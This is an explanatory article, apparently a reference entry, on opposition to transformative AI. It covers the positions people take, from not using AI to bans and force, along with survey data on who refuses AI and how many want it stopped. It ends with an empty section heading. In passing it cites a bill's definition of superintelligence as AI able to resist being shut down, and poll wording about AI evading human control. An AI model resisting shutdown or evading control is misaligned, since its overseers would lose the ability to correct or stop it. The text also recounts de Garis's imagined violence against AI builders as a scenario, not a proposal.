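# Opposition to transformative AI: who holds it, whether it could become a majority, and whether it may stop others

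## What does it mean to oppose transformative AI?

Opposition to transformative AI is the wish to slow or stop the development of artificial intelligence powerful enough to remake society. Computer scientists, heads of AI companies, evangelical leaders, a retired US admiral and political figures on the left and right have endorsed some version of it. It predates the chatbots that made AI familiar, and its forms differ so much that two people who both "oppose AI" may disagree about nearly everything a government could do. The size of the opposition, its chance of becoming a majority and what a majority might rightly do all depend on which form is meant.

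### The technology in question

The usual definition of transformative AI is based on its effects. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) applies the term to AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky added three more detailed descriptions, any one of which would probably suffice. An AI system could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing another technology that then drives such a change. It could perform the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages, for about what it costs to employ people. Or AI could drive the change directly, for example through very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons. The definition doesn't require AI to be conscious or good at most things.

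Superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a narrower idea. Karnofsky thought that anything superintelligent would very likely be transformative, but that transformative AI need not be superintelligent, because a system that excelled only at generating and testing scientific hypotheses could change the world while lacking many human abilities. The distinction matters because many people who would ban superintelligence also want faster progress on AI for medicine, which might well be transformative. Looser uses of "transformative" add to the confusion. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites consultants who were already describing how AI was transforming business, an effect far smaller than an industrial revolution.

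As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. People still do most of the world's paid work.

### From abstaining to force

Six positions go by the name of opposition. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. Not using AI. A **non-user** does not use AI tools, for whatever reason, including lack of money, need or interest.
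2. Refusing AI. A **refuser** could use or build AI and decides not to, on grounds of principle or distrust.
3. Wanting AI development to go more slowly.
4. Wanting a **conditional prohibition**, a ban that ends once a stated condition holds, such as proof of safety.
5. Wanting a **permanent prohibition**, a ban with no condition for ending it.
6. Being ready to force others to stop.

An **opponent** is someone who wants everyone to slow or stop AI development, whether or not they use AI themselves. Opponents include people who want a slower pace or a prohibition of either kind, and those who would use force to get one. Abstaining from AI does not by itself make someone an opponent.

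The positions are listed in order of how much their holders demand of other people. Non-users demand nothing, while supporters of a prohibition demand a good deal, since a state that bans something must be prepared to punish those who do it anyway. The readiness to use force differs from support for a prohibition because private people would do the coercing, by sabotage or violence and without legal authority (whether anything could justify that is a question for ethics).

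Some of these positions differ less than the list suggests. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for a slower pace by proposing to delay superintelligence to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers think people can slow superintelligence but cannot prevent it. A delay to a fixed date ends on its own, but a ban that lasts until a condition is met may never end, and it is effectively permanent if nobody can meet the condition. Even a ban meant to be permanent lasts only until a legislature repeals it. The practical difference is that opponents must act to extend a delay, while developers must act to end a conditional ban.

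A position also has to specify which AI it opposes. Someone may want a permanent ban on superintelligence but no restrictions on AI that designs drugs. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar combined two positions in one bill. According to Common Dreams, the bill would halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal body had set safety rules, and would ban superintelligence completely. The Common Dreams article describes superintelligent programs as ones that can surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. Read literally, that would exclude a system that people could always switch off, so even this permanent ban may have something like a safety condition in its definition.

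Whether people use AI can differ from whether they want laws against it, as three imaginary people illustrate. Marta translates contracts and uses a chatbot every working day, but she would vote for a law against superintelligence because she believes nobody knows how to control one. Daniel illustrates children's books, refuses to use image generators and turns away clients who use them. But he trusts governments even less than he trusts software companies, and would vote against any law on AI. Ruth is eighty-one, has never had occasion to try a chatbot and has no opinion on such laws.

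Marta is the only one of the three who opposes transformative AI, but someone who judged by use would count her as a supporter and the other two as opponents. She isn't necessarily a hypocrite. She can think current tools are harmless but future ones will be dangerous, or recognize that giving up AI herself would not slow any laboratory. Daniel avoids AI but does not want to ban it, much like a vegetarian who does not want to outlaw meat.

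### A minority of whom?

Whether opponents are a minority depends on which group they are compared with and which position counts as opposition. In a US poll that campaigners against superintelligence released in October 2025, 30% of adults said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and another 34% said developers should wait for confirmation of its safety, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Only a minority of American adults therefore supported a permanent prohibition, but 64% supported either a permanent or a conditional one. Other pollsters offered different choices and found that a majority preferred safe deployment to an outright ban, as in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026).

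Americans are only about 4% of the world's population, so if all of them wanted a ban and nobody else did, opponents would still be a small minority worldwide.

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asking what pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one, so no option had a majority. Researchers who would be more optimistic if progress slowed may still not want a law to slow it. The answers are also three years old, a long time in this field.

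A later survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, with 475 participants by The Decoder's count, came closer to a question about policy. A notable minority favoured halting research on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a human can) until methods exist for fully controlling it. The majority either did not support a halt or thought one unenforceable, according to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*. But someone who thinks a halt is unenforceable may still want one, which would make them an opponent.

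Asking researchers and the public the same question allows a better comparison than separate polls, whose wording may differ. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) compares the two groups' views on whether developers should never build AI that has experiences of its own. On a scale with zero as its midpoint, researchers disagreed on average (−0.70), while the public leaned very slightly towards agreement (0.20). This question is narrower than whether to oppose transformative AI, but the result shows that researchers can oppose a proposal that the public mildly supports.

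The relevant group depends on the purpose. A national ban needs the support of that nation's voters, or at least their representatives. A worldwide ban needs the support of many governments. A strike would need only the researchers who build AI. If the question is who must consent to a danger, the relevant group is everyone exposed to it.

### Relinquishment, war, pause, prohibition

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the case for stopping in a *Wired* article, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics threaten humanity in a way that nuclear weapons do not, because their products may copy themselves and a small group could make them with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large facilities. He thought defensive shields would be as dangerous as the technologies they were meant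 to stop, and that escape into space would leave most people behind. He therefore proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy's model was the abandonment of biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally before an international convention banned them in 1972. He wanted a similar system of verification, on an unprecedented scale, together with an ethical code for scientists and a willingness to blow the whistle. He named no condition under which the abandoned research might resume, so his position is closest to permanent prohibition, though only of technologies he considered too dangerous, not of computing as a whole. He was also a potential refuser, writing that he would be morally obliged to stop his own work on making software more reliable if he came to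 believe it made the world worse. He rejected force outright. Although he found merit in a passage about dependence on machines by Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's, he called Kaczynski's acts murderous.

Critics responded within weeks. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) dismissed relinquishment as unrealistic and accused Joy of ignoring earlier thought on the subject. The first criticism has some merit. Joy himself conceded that these technologies are far more commercial than military, and that inspecting them would reduce people's privacy and expose companies' secrets. By contrast, governments that renounced germ warfare gave up little of commercial value.

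Hugo de Garis, who built artificial brains for a living, called for a world conference on the "artilect debate" in *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989). An artilect is his word for an artificial intellect far above the human level. In *The Artilect War* (2001), he predicted that the debate would split humanity in two. "Cosmists" would see building artilects as the destiny of the species and accept the risk of extinction. "Terrans" would reply that the risk is zero only if nobody ever builds one, which is the simplest form of the argument for permanent prohibition.

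De Garis expected the Terrans to go further. In a later paper that summarises the book under the same title, he imagined assassinations of company heads and arson at robot factories, then a Terran "first strike" against the builders while humans could still win, and finally a war with billions of dead. That number deserves little weight, because he got it by extending a curve of war deaths that starts with Napoleon. The reasoning he gave the Terrans is worth taking more seriously. If artilects might kill everyone, and people can stop them only early, some will see killing millions of builders as the lesser evil.

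De Garis described this position without recommending it. He called himself a Cosmist in private and a Terran in public. In 2001 he thought it was too early to stop research, but he wanted people to have the choice of stopping before it was too late. By the definition above, he was not yet an opponent. He had expected nine in ten people at his lectures to side with the Terrans, but they split about evenly. People who attend a talk on artificial brains are not representative of humanity, and he let them answer only yes or no.

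This ballot did not cover the positions taken in the two large appeals of the 2020s, both from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In March 2023, the institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it sought no ban on AI research in general or on products already on the market. The letter was a call for a slower pace. It also contained an element of conditional prohibition, since it said developers should build powerful systems only once confident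 that the risks are manageable, but its only firm term was the minimum of six months.

Some of the first people to sign ran AI companies. Fortune (2023) listed Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture alongside Elon Musk. Someone who builds AI can oppose it for the same reason Marta can, which is that a company loses ground if it stops alone but not if its rivals stop too. The institute's staff believed that even the leading laboratories would have liked to pause but felt they couldn't. A less charitable reader would add that a pause also helps companies that are behind.

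Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the second appeal, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. The statement's one-sentence demand is a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 134,000 people have signed, by the institute's count. This conditional prohibition reverses the default of the 2023 proposal, under which training would have resumed after a six-month pause unless somebody objected. The 2025 ban would stay until somebody showed that both conditions held, but the signatories named no body to judge that. The definition of superintelligence also varies, since the statement covers AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive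 tasks and the institute's press release uses "most". With systems as capable as those of 2026, that difference could decide whether a given project is legal.

The signatories do not all hold the same position either. Hardin (2026) collected their comments in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, denied that it was a ban "in the usual sense" and called it a requirement for adequate safety measures. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, wanted rapid development of AI tools that cure diseases, but thought superintelligent machines immoral and completely unnecessary. Proof that engineers could control such a machine would presumably resolve Russell's objection, but it might not resolve Moore's. Moore could still appeal to the second condition, which keeps the ban in place until the public supports lifting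 it, even if scientists reach a consensus.

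## Who refuses to use AI, and why?

About half of American adults never use an AI chatbot. Some have never heard of chatbots, some find them confusing, and many see no reason to use them. People who refuse to use AI on principle or out of distrust are a smaller group, and some of them refuse one kind of AI but use another.

### The non-users

Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026) found that 51% of US adults do not use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults. The share rises with age, from 34% of adults under 30 to 39% of those aged 30 to 49, 58% of those aged 50 to 64 and 77% of those 65 and older. By race and ethnicity, it is 54% among White adults, 51% among Black adults, 50% among Hispanic adults and 29% among English-speaking Asian adults.

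*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the full report on the same survey, found that non-use also varies with income. About 59% of people with lower incomes never use chatbots, against 34% of those with higher incomes. Men and women differed by only three percentage points, and supporters of the two main parties by one. Adults under 30 are the most likely to expect AI to harm society but the least likely to be non-users, which suggests that non-use is not mainly a protest.

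Pew asked the non-users to rate five possible reasons for staying away:

| Reason | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested in using chatbots | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust chatbots to give accurate information | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% |

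None of the five reasons is a moral one. Someone who thinks AI companies stole the books they trained their models on could only choose "not interested" or call all five irrelevant. Worries about privacy and accuracy do count as distrust, but they may not keep people away for good. For example, someone who doubts a chatbot's medical advice might still expect to try one next month.

Pew also asked non-users how likely they were to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and 40% answered "not at all likely". Non-users make up 51% of US adults, so about 20% of US adults (0.51 × 0.40) are firm non-users.

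This figure is an upper limit on firm refusal among non-users. A firm refuser would presumably answer "not at all likely", but so would people who have no objection to AI. Ruth, the 81-year-old who has never had occasion to try a chatbot, might well give that answer. In the same survey, 13% of adults had heard nothing at all about chatbots, so they can't be refusing to use them. If none of them uses one, they make up about a quarter of all non-users.

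The 20% also leaves out refusers who do use chatbots. An office worker may object to AI but use it because her employer insists, and Daniel, the illustrator who refuses image generators, may still ask a chatbot about his tax return. People who avoid chatbots may also use AI in other ways. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Since 51% never use chatbots, the two groups must overlap by at least 11% of adults, which is more than a fifth of the non-users. The true overlap is probably larger.

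### Why other surveys find fewer

Verasight's *Most Americans use AI, but oppose building more data centers* (2026) reports that 26.5% of 1,000 US adults said in May 2026 that they never use AI in their day-to-day lives. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 38% of 1,090 adults said in November 2025 that they never use AI for personal activities.

The wording probably explains much of the difference. Pew asked about chatbots and named three of them, while Verasight and NORC asked about "AI". People who talk to a voice assistant or read AI search summaries can truthfully say they use AI but never use a chatbot. Timing explains less, because NORC asked three months before Pew, while use was rising, and still found fewer non-users.

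The surveys also sample people differently. Pew recruits its panel by post from randomly chosen addresses, and it interviewed 189 people by telephone for this survey. Verasight recruits some of its panel from random addresses but finds others through text messages and online targeting, which probably brings in more people who are comfortable with technology. Among adults 65 and older, 77% were non-users in Pew's survey, compared with 34% in Verasight's. The difference in wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because older Americans are also less likely than others to read AI search summaries.

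The ceiling depends on which survey is used. If 40% of Verasight's non-users were as firm as Pew's, about 11% of adults would be firm non-users of AI in general. This estimate is rough because people who avoid every kind of AI may be more determined than people who avoid chatbots.

### Unable, uninterested or unwilling

*Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults between May and August 2025 and tried to separate people who cannot use chatbots from people who choose not to. Of the 373 who had not used a chatbot in the past year, 151 (40.5%) did not know that chatbots existed or did not know how to use them. The other 222 (59.5%), whom the researchers called deliberate non-users, preferred not to use chatbots or saw no use for them.

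"Deliberate" is a broader word than "refuser". It includes both a retired plumber who can't think of anything to ask a chatbot and a translator who thinks chatbots are ruining her profession. The 59.5% may also be too high for Italy as a whole. Participants volunteered after seeing the survey on social media, in messaging apps or in newspapers, and 69% were graduates, compared with about 15% of the Italian population. A sample with fewer graduates would probably contain more people who lack the skills.

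Savoldi and colleagues also estimated how chatbot use varies with sex and age among people with similar education, income and region. They reported odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of using a chatbot divided by the chance of not using one. Women's odds were 0.40 times men's, so in a group where 90% of men used chatbots (odds of 9 to 1), 78% of women would (3.6 to 1). The odds for people 65 and older were 0.11 times those of the youngest adults, so if 90% of the youngest adults used chatbots, about half of the oldest group would. Part of these gaps reflects experience with older tools such as machine translation and voice assistants. After adjusting for that experience, the ratios were 0.44 for women and 0.15 for the oldest group. The gap between the sexes also grew with age, from 5 percentage points among people under 35 to 17 points among those 65 and older.

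These ratios describe who uses chatbots. Non-users include people who cannot work a chatbot as well as people who object to it, so the ratios do not show that women or older people refuse more often. The gap in use between men and women has nearly vanished in the United States, where Pew found that 47% of women and 50% of men use chatbots.

In a much larger survey based on random addresses, the UK government's science and technology department (DSIT, 2026) collected answers from 30,698 people aged 16 and over between November 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 59% had used generative AI (mainly tools that produce text, images, video or music) in the previous three months, and about 41% had not. Among non-users who answered online, 44% preferred to do things without AI, 33% worried about privacy or security, 32% felt they did not know enough to use it, and 31% thought it might be inaccurate. The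 14% of non-users who filled in a paper questionnaire were not asked this question. They are probably less at ease with computers, so the share of all non-users who feel they do not know enough may be higher than 32%.

Many people who use AI also limit their use. In a June 2026 Deltapoll survey of 2,055 UK adults, 42% said they deliberately limit how much AI they use, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026). The most common reason was concern about data privacy, security and compliance (29%), followed by a preference for continuing to work in the current way (22%). Limiting is weaker than refusing, and it need not involve distrust. For example, a nurse may keep patients' records out of a chatbot because her hospital forbids it.

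Members of Generation Z were more likely than older adults to use AI regularly and also more likely to limit their use. Both can be true because people who never use AI have nothing to limit. Some people who limited their use were positive about AI, so the 42% is not a count of people who refuse to use it, let alone of those who oppose it.

King's College London also concluded that people who choose not to use AI do not do so for lack of skill. Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues (2026) wrote more cautiously in the survey report, *AI: the growing UK pushback*, that rejection is not simply due to a lack of skills. Their wording fits better with DSIT's finding that about a third of non-users felt they knew too little. Even skilled people who want to avoid AI may not manage it, since most people in the King's survey thought avoiding it would be difficult or impossible.

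### Objections of principle

Some artists refuse to use AI or to supply it with their work. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 15 queer artists in the United States, recruited through Reddit and Twitter. Eight never used generative AI, six used it rarely and one sometimes. Nine disliked it, six of them strongly. Many of the artists valued art as something people make with and for each other, and thought companies develop and sell generative AI in ways that undermine those relationships, for example by exploiting workers.

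The artists' use of generative AI did not always match their feelings about it. One who made crafts never used it but felt neutral about it, while another who painted and wrote fan fiction strongly disliked it but used it on rare occasions. Asking people whether they use AI is therefore a poor way to tell whether they object to it on principle. The sample was fifteen volunteers from two websites, so it cannot establish how common refusal is among artists.

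Taylor and colleagues also describe writers who refuse to help build AI, a kind of refusal that surveys of AI use would not record. Some fan fiction writers have taken their stories off public websites so that companies cannot train models on them. Others have written sexually explicit stories to spoil the training data.

A boycott can also target a single company's AI. Support for "QuitGPT", a proposed boycott of ChatGPT, surged after OpenAI signed a deal with the US Department of War in February 2026 over military use of its AI (Euronews, 2026). Someone who cancels a ChatGPT subscription over that deal acts on principle, but may switch to a competitor's AI.

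In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025), O'Brien, Parker and colleagues surveyed 868 scientists who write computer programs for their research. Of these, 210 who had never tried AI programming tools or had given them up explained why in their own words. Ethical concerns came up in 45 answers (21%), as often as the wish to develop or keep one's own programming skills. Slightly fewer people said they had no need for the tools (42), saved no time with them (41) or found them unreliable (40).

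The ethical answers were mostly about the environmental impact of AI (25 answers) and the conduct of the companies that make it (24), with some people raising both. One scientist called the training of AI "basically theft". Better tools would not resolve these objections, whereas people who found AI slow or inaccurate in the summer of 2025 may have changed their minds as it improved.

The 45 respondents who raised ethical concerns were about 5% of the survey sample. That figure is not an estimate for scientists in general, because O'Brien and colleagues recruited through mailing lists and online communities, nearly all respondents worked in the United States, and graduate students were the largest group. The questions were also about programming, so a biologist who refuses to write code with AI might still use it to polish a grant application.

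Of the survey's 868 respondents, 809 worked in higher education, but only four were in the humanities and one in law. O'Brien and colleagues cite a nationally representative survey of academic scientists in which 65% used AI in their research at least some of the time. The rest may have refused to use it, or may have had no use for it.

Religious communities can refuse a technology collectively. Old Order Amish churches, for example, decide together which technologies their members may use, so a member may live without AI and never have considered whether to use it. Whether that member is refusing AI or simply not using it depends on whether obeying a rule counts as deciding. Gottfried and colleagues broke down chatbot use by sex, race, age, income and party but not by religion, although Pew uses its panel members' religious affiliation to weight the results. Religious objections to AI do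 not always lead to refusal, as the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore's enthusiasm for medical AI shows.

### Declining to build

It is hard to know how many AI developers have stopped work for reasons of conscience, as Bill Joy said he might, partly because unbuilt systems leave few traces. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) examines the closest documented equivalent, organisations' decisions to abandon AI systems or never start building them.

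The reasons for abandoning AI systems differed greatly between two sources. A public database of AI incidents included 91 abandoned systems, and ethical concerns such as discrimination or surveillance had contributed to 81 of the decisions. In a survey, 28 people who work on AI systems described 12 that their organisations had abandoned and 5 that they thought should have been. Ethical concerns were a factor in only 3 of these 17 cases, while difficulties in development, such as poor data or a model that did not work well enough, were a factor in 14.

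The contrast arises from how each set of cases was found. The database collects public controversies, and organisations had already put 77 of its 91 systems into use before withdrawing them, often after criticism from campaigners or journalists. Many of the projects in the survey ended before release, when few outsiders knew of them. The survey's 28 respondents were volunteers from professional networks and are not representative of the industry, but their answers suggest that AI projects often end for reasons that have little to do with conscience. Some said their organisation might return to an abandoned project if it had more staff or time, so those projects were probably not abandoned on principle.

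Some individual developers refuse to work on a system, usually because of its purpose. Chappidi and Singh cite research on technology workers who tried to stop their employers from taking contracts the workers found objectionable, including military ones. An engineer who will not work on weapons may be happy to work on chatbots. A researcher who turns down a job at an AI company appears in neither set of cases, because the company can hire someone else and the project goes ahead.

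### How many refuse on moral grounds?

None of these results shows what share of people refuse AI because they think using it is wrong. Pew did not offer a moral reason as an answer option. In the two British surveys, the leading reasons were preference, privacy, lack of knowledge and doubts about accuracy. "Preferring to do without AI" could describe either a habit or a conviction. O'Brien and colleagues found moral reasons, but only among scientists and only about programming.

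In NORC's November 2025 survey, 38% of adults never used AI in their personal lives, and 43% of those non-users had no trust at all in the information it provides. About 16% of all adults (0.38 × 0.43) therefore neither used AI personally nor trusted its information at all. Distrust may have kept some of them from using AI, while others may have distrusted it because they had never tried it.

Non-users are also more pessimistic about AI's effect on society. NORC found that 65% of them expected AI to make US society worse over the next 20 years, compared with 31% of daily users. But 19% of non-users expected AI to make society better, so even a thorough count of non-users would include some people who welcome the technology.

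Pollsters could get closer by asking non-users whether they would use AI if it were accurate, private, free and easy, and then asking those who still said no to explain why in their own words. Savoldi and colleagues did part of this when they asked Italian non-users what might lead them to adopt chatbots. About 71 of the 222 deliberate non-users said they had no interest at all in ever doing so, an answer that either the retired plumber or the translator could give.

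## How many people want AI development stopped, and who are they?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but far fewer want it stopped. A majority choose a ban on more powerful AI when the only alternative is no regulation, but about a fifth do when the alternative is mandatory safety standards. Americans who object to superhuman AI are more likely to be older, female and white than those who welcome it, and most have used AI themselves.

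### From "too fast" to "never"

Pollsters often measure how many people want AI development to slow down by asking whether it is too fast. The Associated Press-NORC Center (AP-NORC) asked 2,140 US adults this question between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that, of 5,119 adults surveyed in February 2026, 63% said "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly".

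The two polls agree less than their headline figures suggest, because 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds. Excluding those who were not sure, the share of Pew's respondents who said AI was advancing too quickly rises from 63% to 75% (63 ÷ 84). Some people who would have told Pew they were unsure may have told AP-NORC that the pace was about right.

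Other polls found somewhat smaller majorities. In March 2026, 57% of 6,594 people in online panels told Blue Rose Research (2026) that AI was moving too fast. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, about six in ten registered voters said the same about the use of AI. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reported that only half did in a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters. A new organisation commissioned that poll. Its founder, Alex Bores, had been a leading target of the AI industry during his unsuccessful run for Congress.

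People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a law to slow it. Daniel, the illustrator who trusts governments less than software companies, could give that answer and still vote against any restriction. The answer also doesn't show which kind of AI people have in mind. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that 1,000 registered voters surveyed in July 2026 worried most about immediate risks to themselves and their families. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be thinking of a customer-service job and have no view on superintelligence.

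In a March 2026 Ipsos poll, 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a digest from an advocacy group that favours regulation. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported that eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach that manages potential risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. But careful development may still be quick, so the eight in ten are not all opponents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, concluded that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

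The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll included more direct questions about stopping, and 30% of adults said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that the firm surveyed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reaching them through text messages and a panel. The firm described two kinds of AI to respondents before asking about them. Expert-level AI would perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks and pursue complex goals on its own. Superhuman AI would significantly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it is roughly the same as superintelligence.

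| View of how developers should proceed | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is shown to be safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Answers the firm classed as ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

Support for a permanent prohibition was much lower for expert-level AI than for superhuman AI. The expert-level figure is probably the better guide to opinion on transformative AI. The firm described expert-level AI as able to do original scientific research without human guidance, as well as work in medicine, law, software and corporate strategy. A system that could do all this would probably meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, even if it were no better than the best people.

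The sponsor's summary, the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), states that only 5% of adults support the status quo of fast, unregulated development. This counts only those who wanted companies to develop the technology as quickly as possible. Others would have left it to normal business processes, which is arguably a better description of the status quo, and including them triples the figure.

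A year later, Data for Progress, a polling firm, asked over 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar bill. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. The question combined the bill's pause on advanced AI with its permanent ban on superintelligence, so the result doesn't show how many people would support the ban alone.

### Choosing between two policies

Most of these questions asked for a view of one proposal, or of the pace of AI, without making people give anything up. The AI Policy Institute, which publishes polling on AI regulation, used forced choices to find out which policy people would pick over another. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording of the three policies:

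- **No regulation.** AI systems would face no requirements, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity.
- **Safety standards**, which the poll called "regulatory guardrails". Companies would have to meet safety and security standards for their most advanced models and build in protections against extreme risks.
- **A ban.** Building AI more powerful than existing systems would be illegal "for the time being", until research had proved that such systems would be safe.

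The institute offered the policies two at a time:

| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |

Standards won both of their pairings by wide margins. The ban had a majority only when standards were not on offer.

If the same voters answered all three questions, at least 29% of them preferred the ban to no regulation but preferred standards to the ban (63 + 66 − 100). The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) similarly interprets the 63% as more a rejection of unregulated AI than a call for prohibition. At most 21% of voters had the ban as their first choice.

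The ban in these questions is conditional and broad. The *Statement on Superintelligence* would allow a slightly better model for designing drugs, but this ban would forbid one if it were more powerful than existing systems. Some people who want a ban on superintelligence would vote against this broader ban, so the 21% does not measure support for the narrower policy.

Another poll also found that Americans prefer regulation to a ban, but it casts doubt on whether they prefer a ban to no regulation. The Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank, found that Americans preferred regulating AI to banning further research by 62% to 18%, according to The Greek Courier (2026), a blog. When the choice was between a ban and unregulated development, 30% chose the ban, 34% chose unregulated development, and more than a third chose neither.

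The difference in wording could explain much of this. Searchlight's ban covered further research, while the AI Policy Institute's was explicitly temporary, ending once researchers had proved more powerful systems safe. The institute also made its unregulated option unattractive by stating that users would bear all the blame for illegal activity while producers faced no new rules. The 63% majority may therefore depend on the ban being temporary and the alternative being unattractive.

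### Would the standards work?

Supporters of a ban can object that the poll gave standards an unfair advantage. According to the question, the required protections would include "preventing AI from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control". Voters who took this at face value could expect standards to give them the safety of a ban and better AI too. But many opponents want a ban because they believe nobody knows how to stop a superintelligent system from evading control. If they are right, the poll offered voters a protection that standards can't currently provide.

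Another question in the same survey gives this objection some support. 82% of voters agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, which is a conditional prohibition on something close to superintelligence. Since 66% preferred standards to a ban, at least 48% favoured both standards and this narrower prohibition (66 + 82 − 100).

These voters' views may be consistent. A law requiring AI not to evade human control would forbid any system whose makers could not meet that requirement. If controlling superintelligence turned out to be impossible, the standards would in effect ban it. Marta, the translator who uses a chatbot every day but would outlaw superintelligence, might well choose standards in this survey.

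Supporters of standards can answer that the poll gave the ban the same advantage. The poll did not mention that companies might move abroad, that other countries might build the forbidden systems, or that patients might wait longer for new treatments. The AI Policy Institute's report describes its central questions as presenting regulation "with the counterargument attached". Several other questions did include arguments against regulation, but these three included none against any policy. A fairer test would tell voters how likely each policy is to fail, but experts disagree about that.

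### Data centres

A ban on building data centres, the large computer facilities where companies train and run AI, has more support than a ban on AI itself. In a Fox News poll, 70% of voters opposed building an AI data centre in their community, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026 and found 49% opposed to a local data centre and 21% in favour. The other 30% took neither side, which probably explains much of the gap between the two polls.

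The AI Policy Institute also asked people to choose between banning new data centres in their community and allowing them. When the data centres would face no rules specific to AI, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose to allow them. When the AI systems in the data centres would have to meet safety rules, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose to allow them.

Support for the data-centre ban fell by 19 percentage points when people were offered rules, compared with 42 points for the ban on more powerful AI. A plausible reason for the smaller drop is that the rules covered security, transparency, extreme risks and support for displaced workers, but not neighbours' concerns about noise, local water supplies and electricity bills.

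The parties also differed when asked to choose between a local ban and data centres with rules. Democrats split evenly, 44% to 44%, and independents nearly so, 41% to 42%, while Republicans preferred data centres with rules by 54% to 29%. When the only alternative was a data centre without rules, 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans chose one with rules. The institute cites these figures in its report to say that majorities of both parties "accept" a local data centre with rules, but fewer than half of Democrats did so when they could choose to have no data centre.

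People who oppose a local data centre do not necessarily oppose AI. Some may want AI development to continue, but not near their homes, while others may see blocking data centres as the most practical way to slow it. A poll could separate the two groups by asking whether people would also object to a data centre a thousand miles away.

### Weaknesses of the polls

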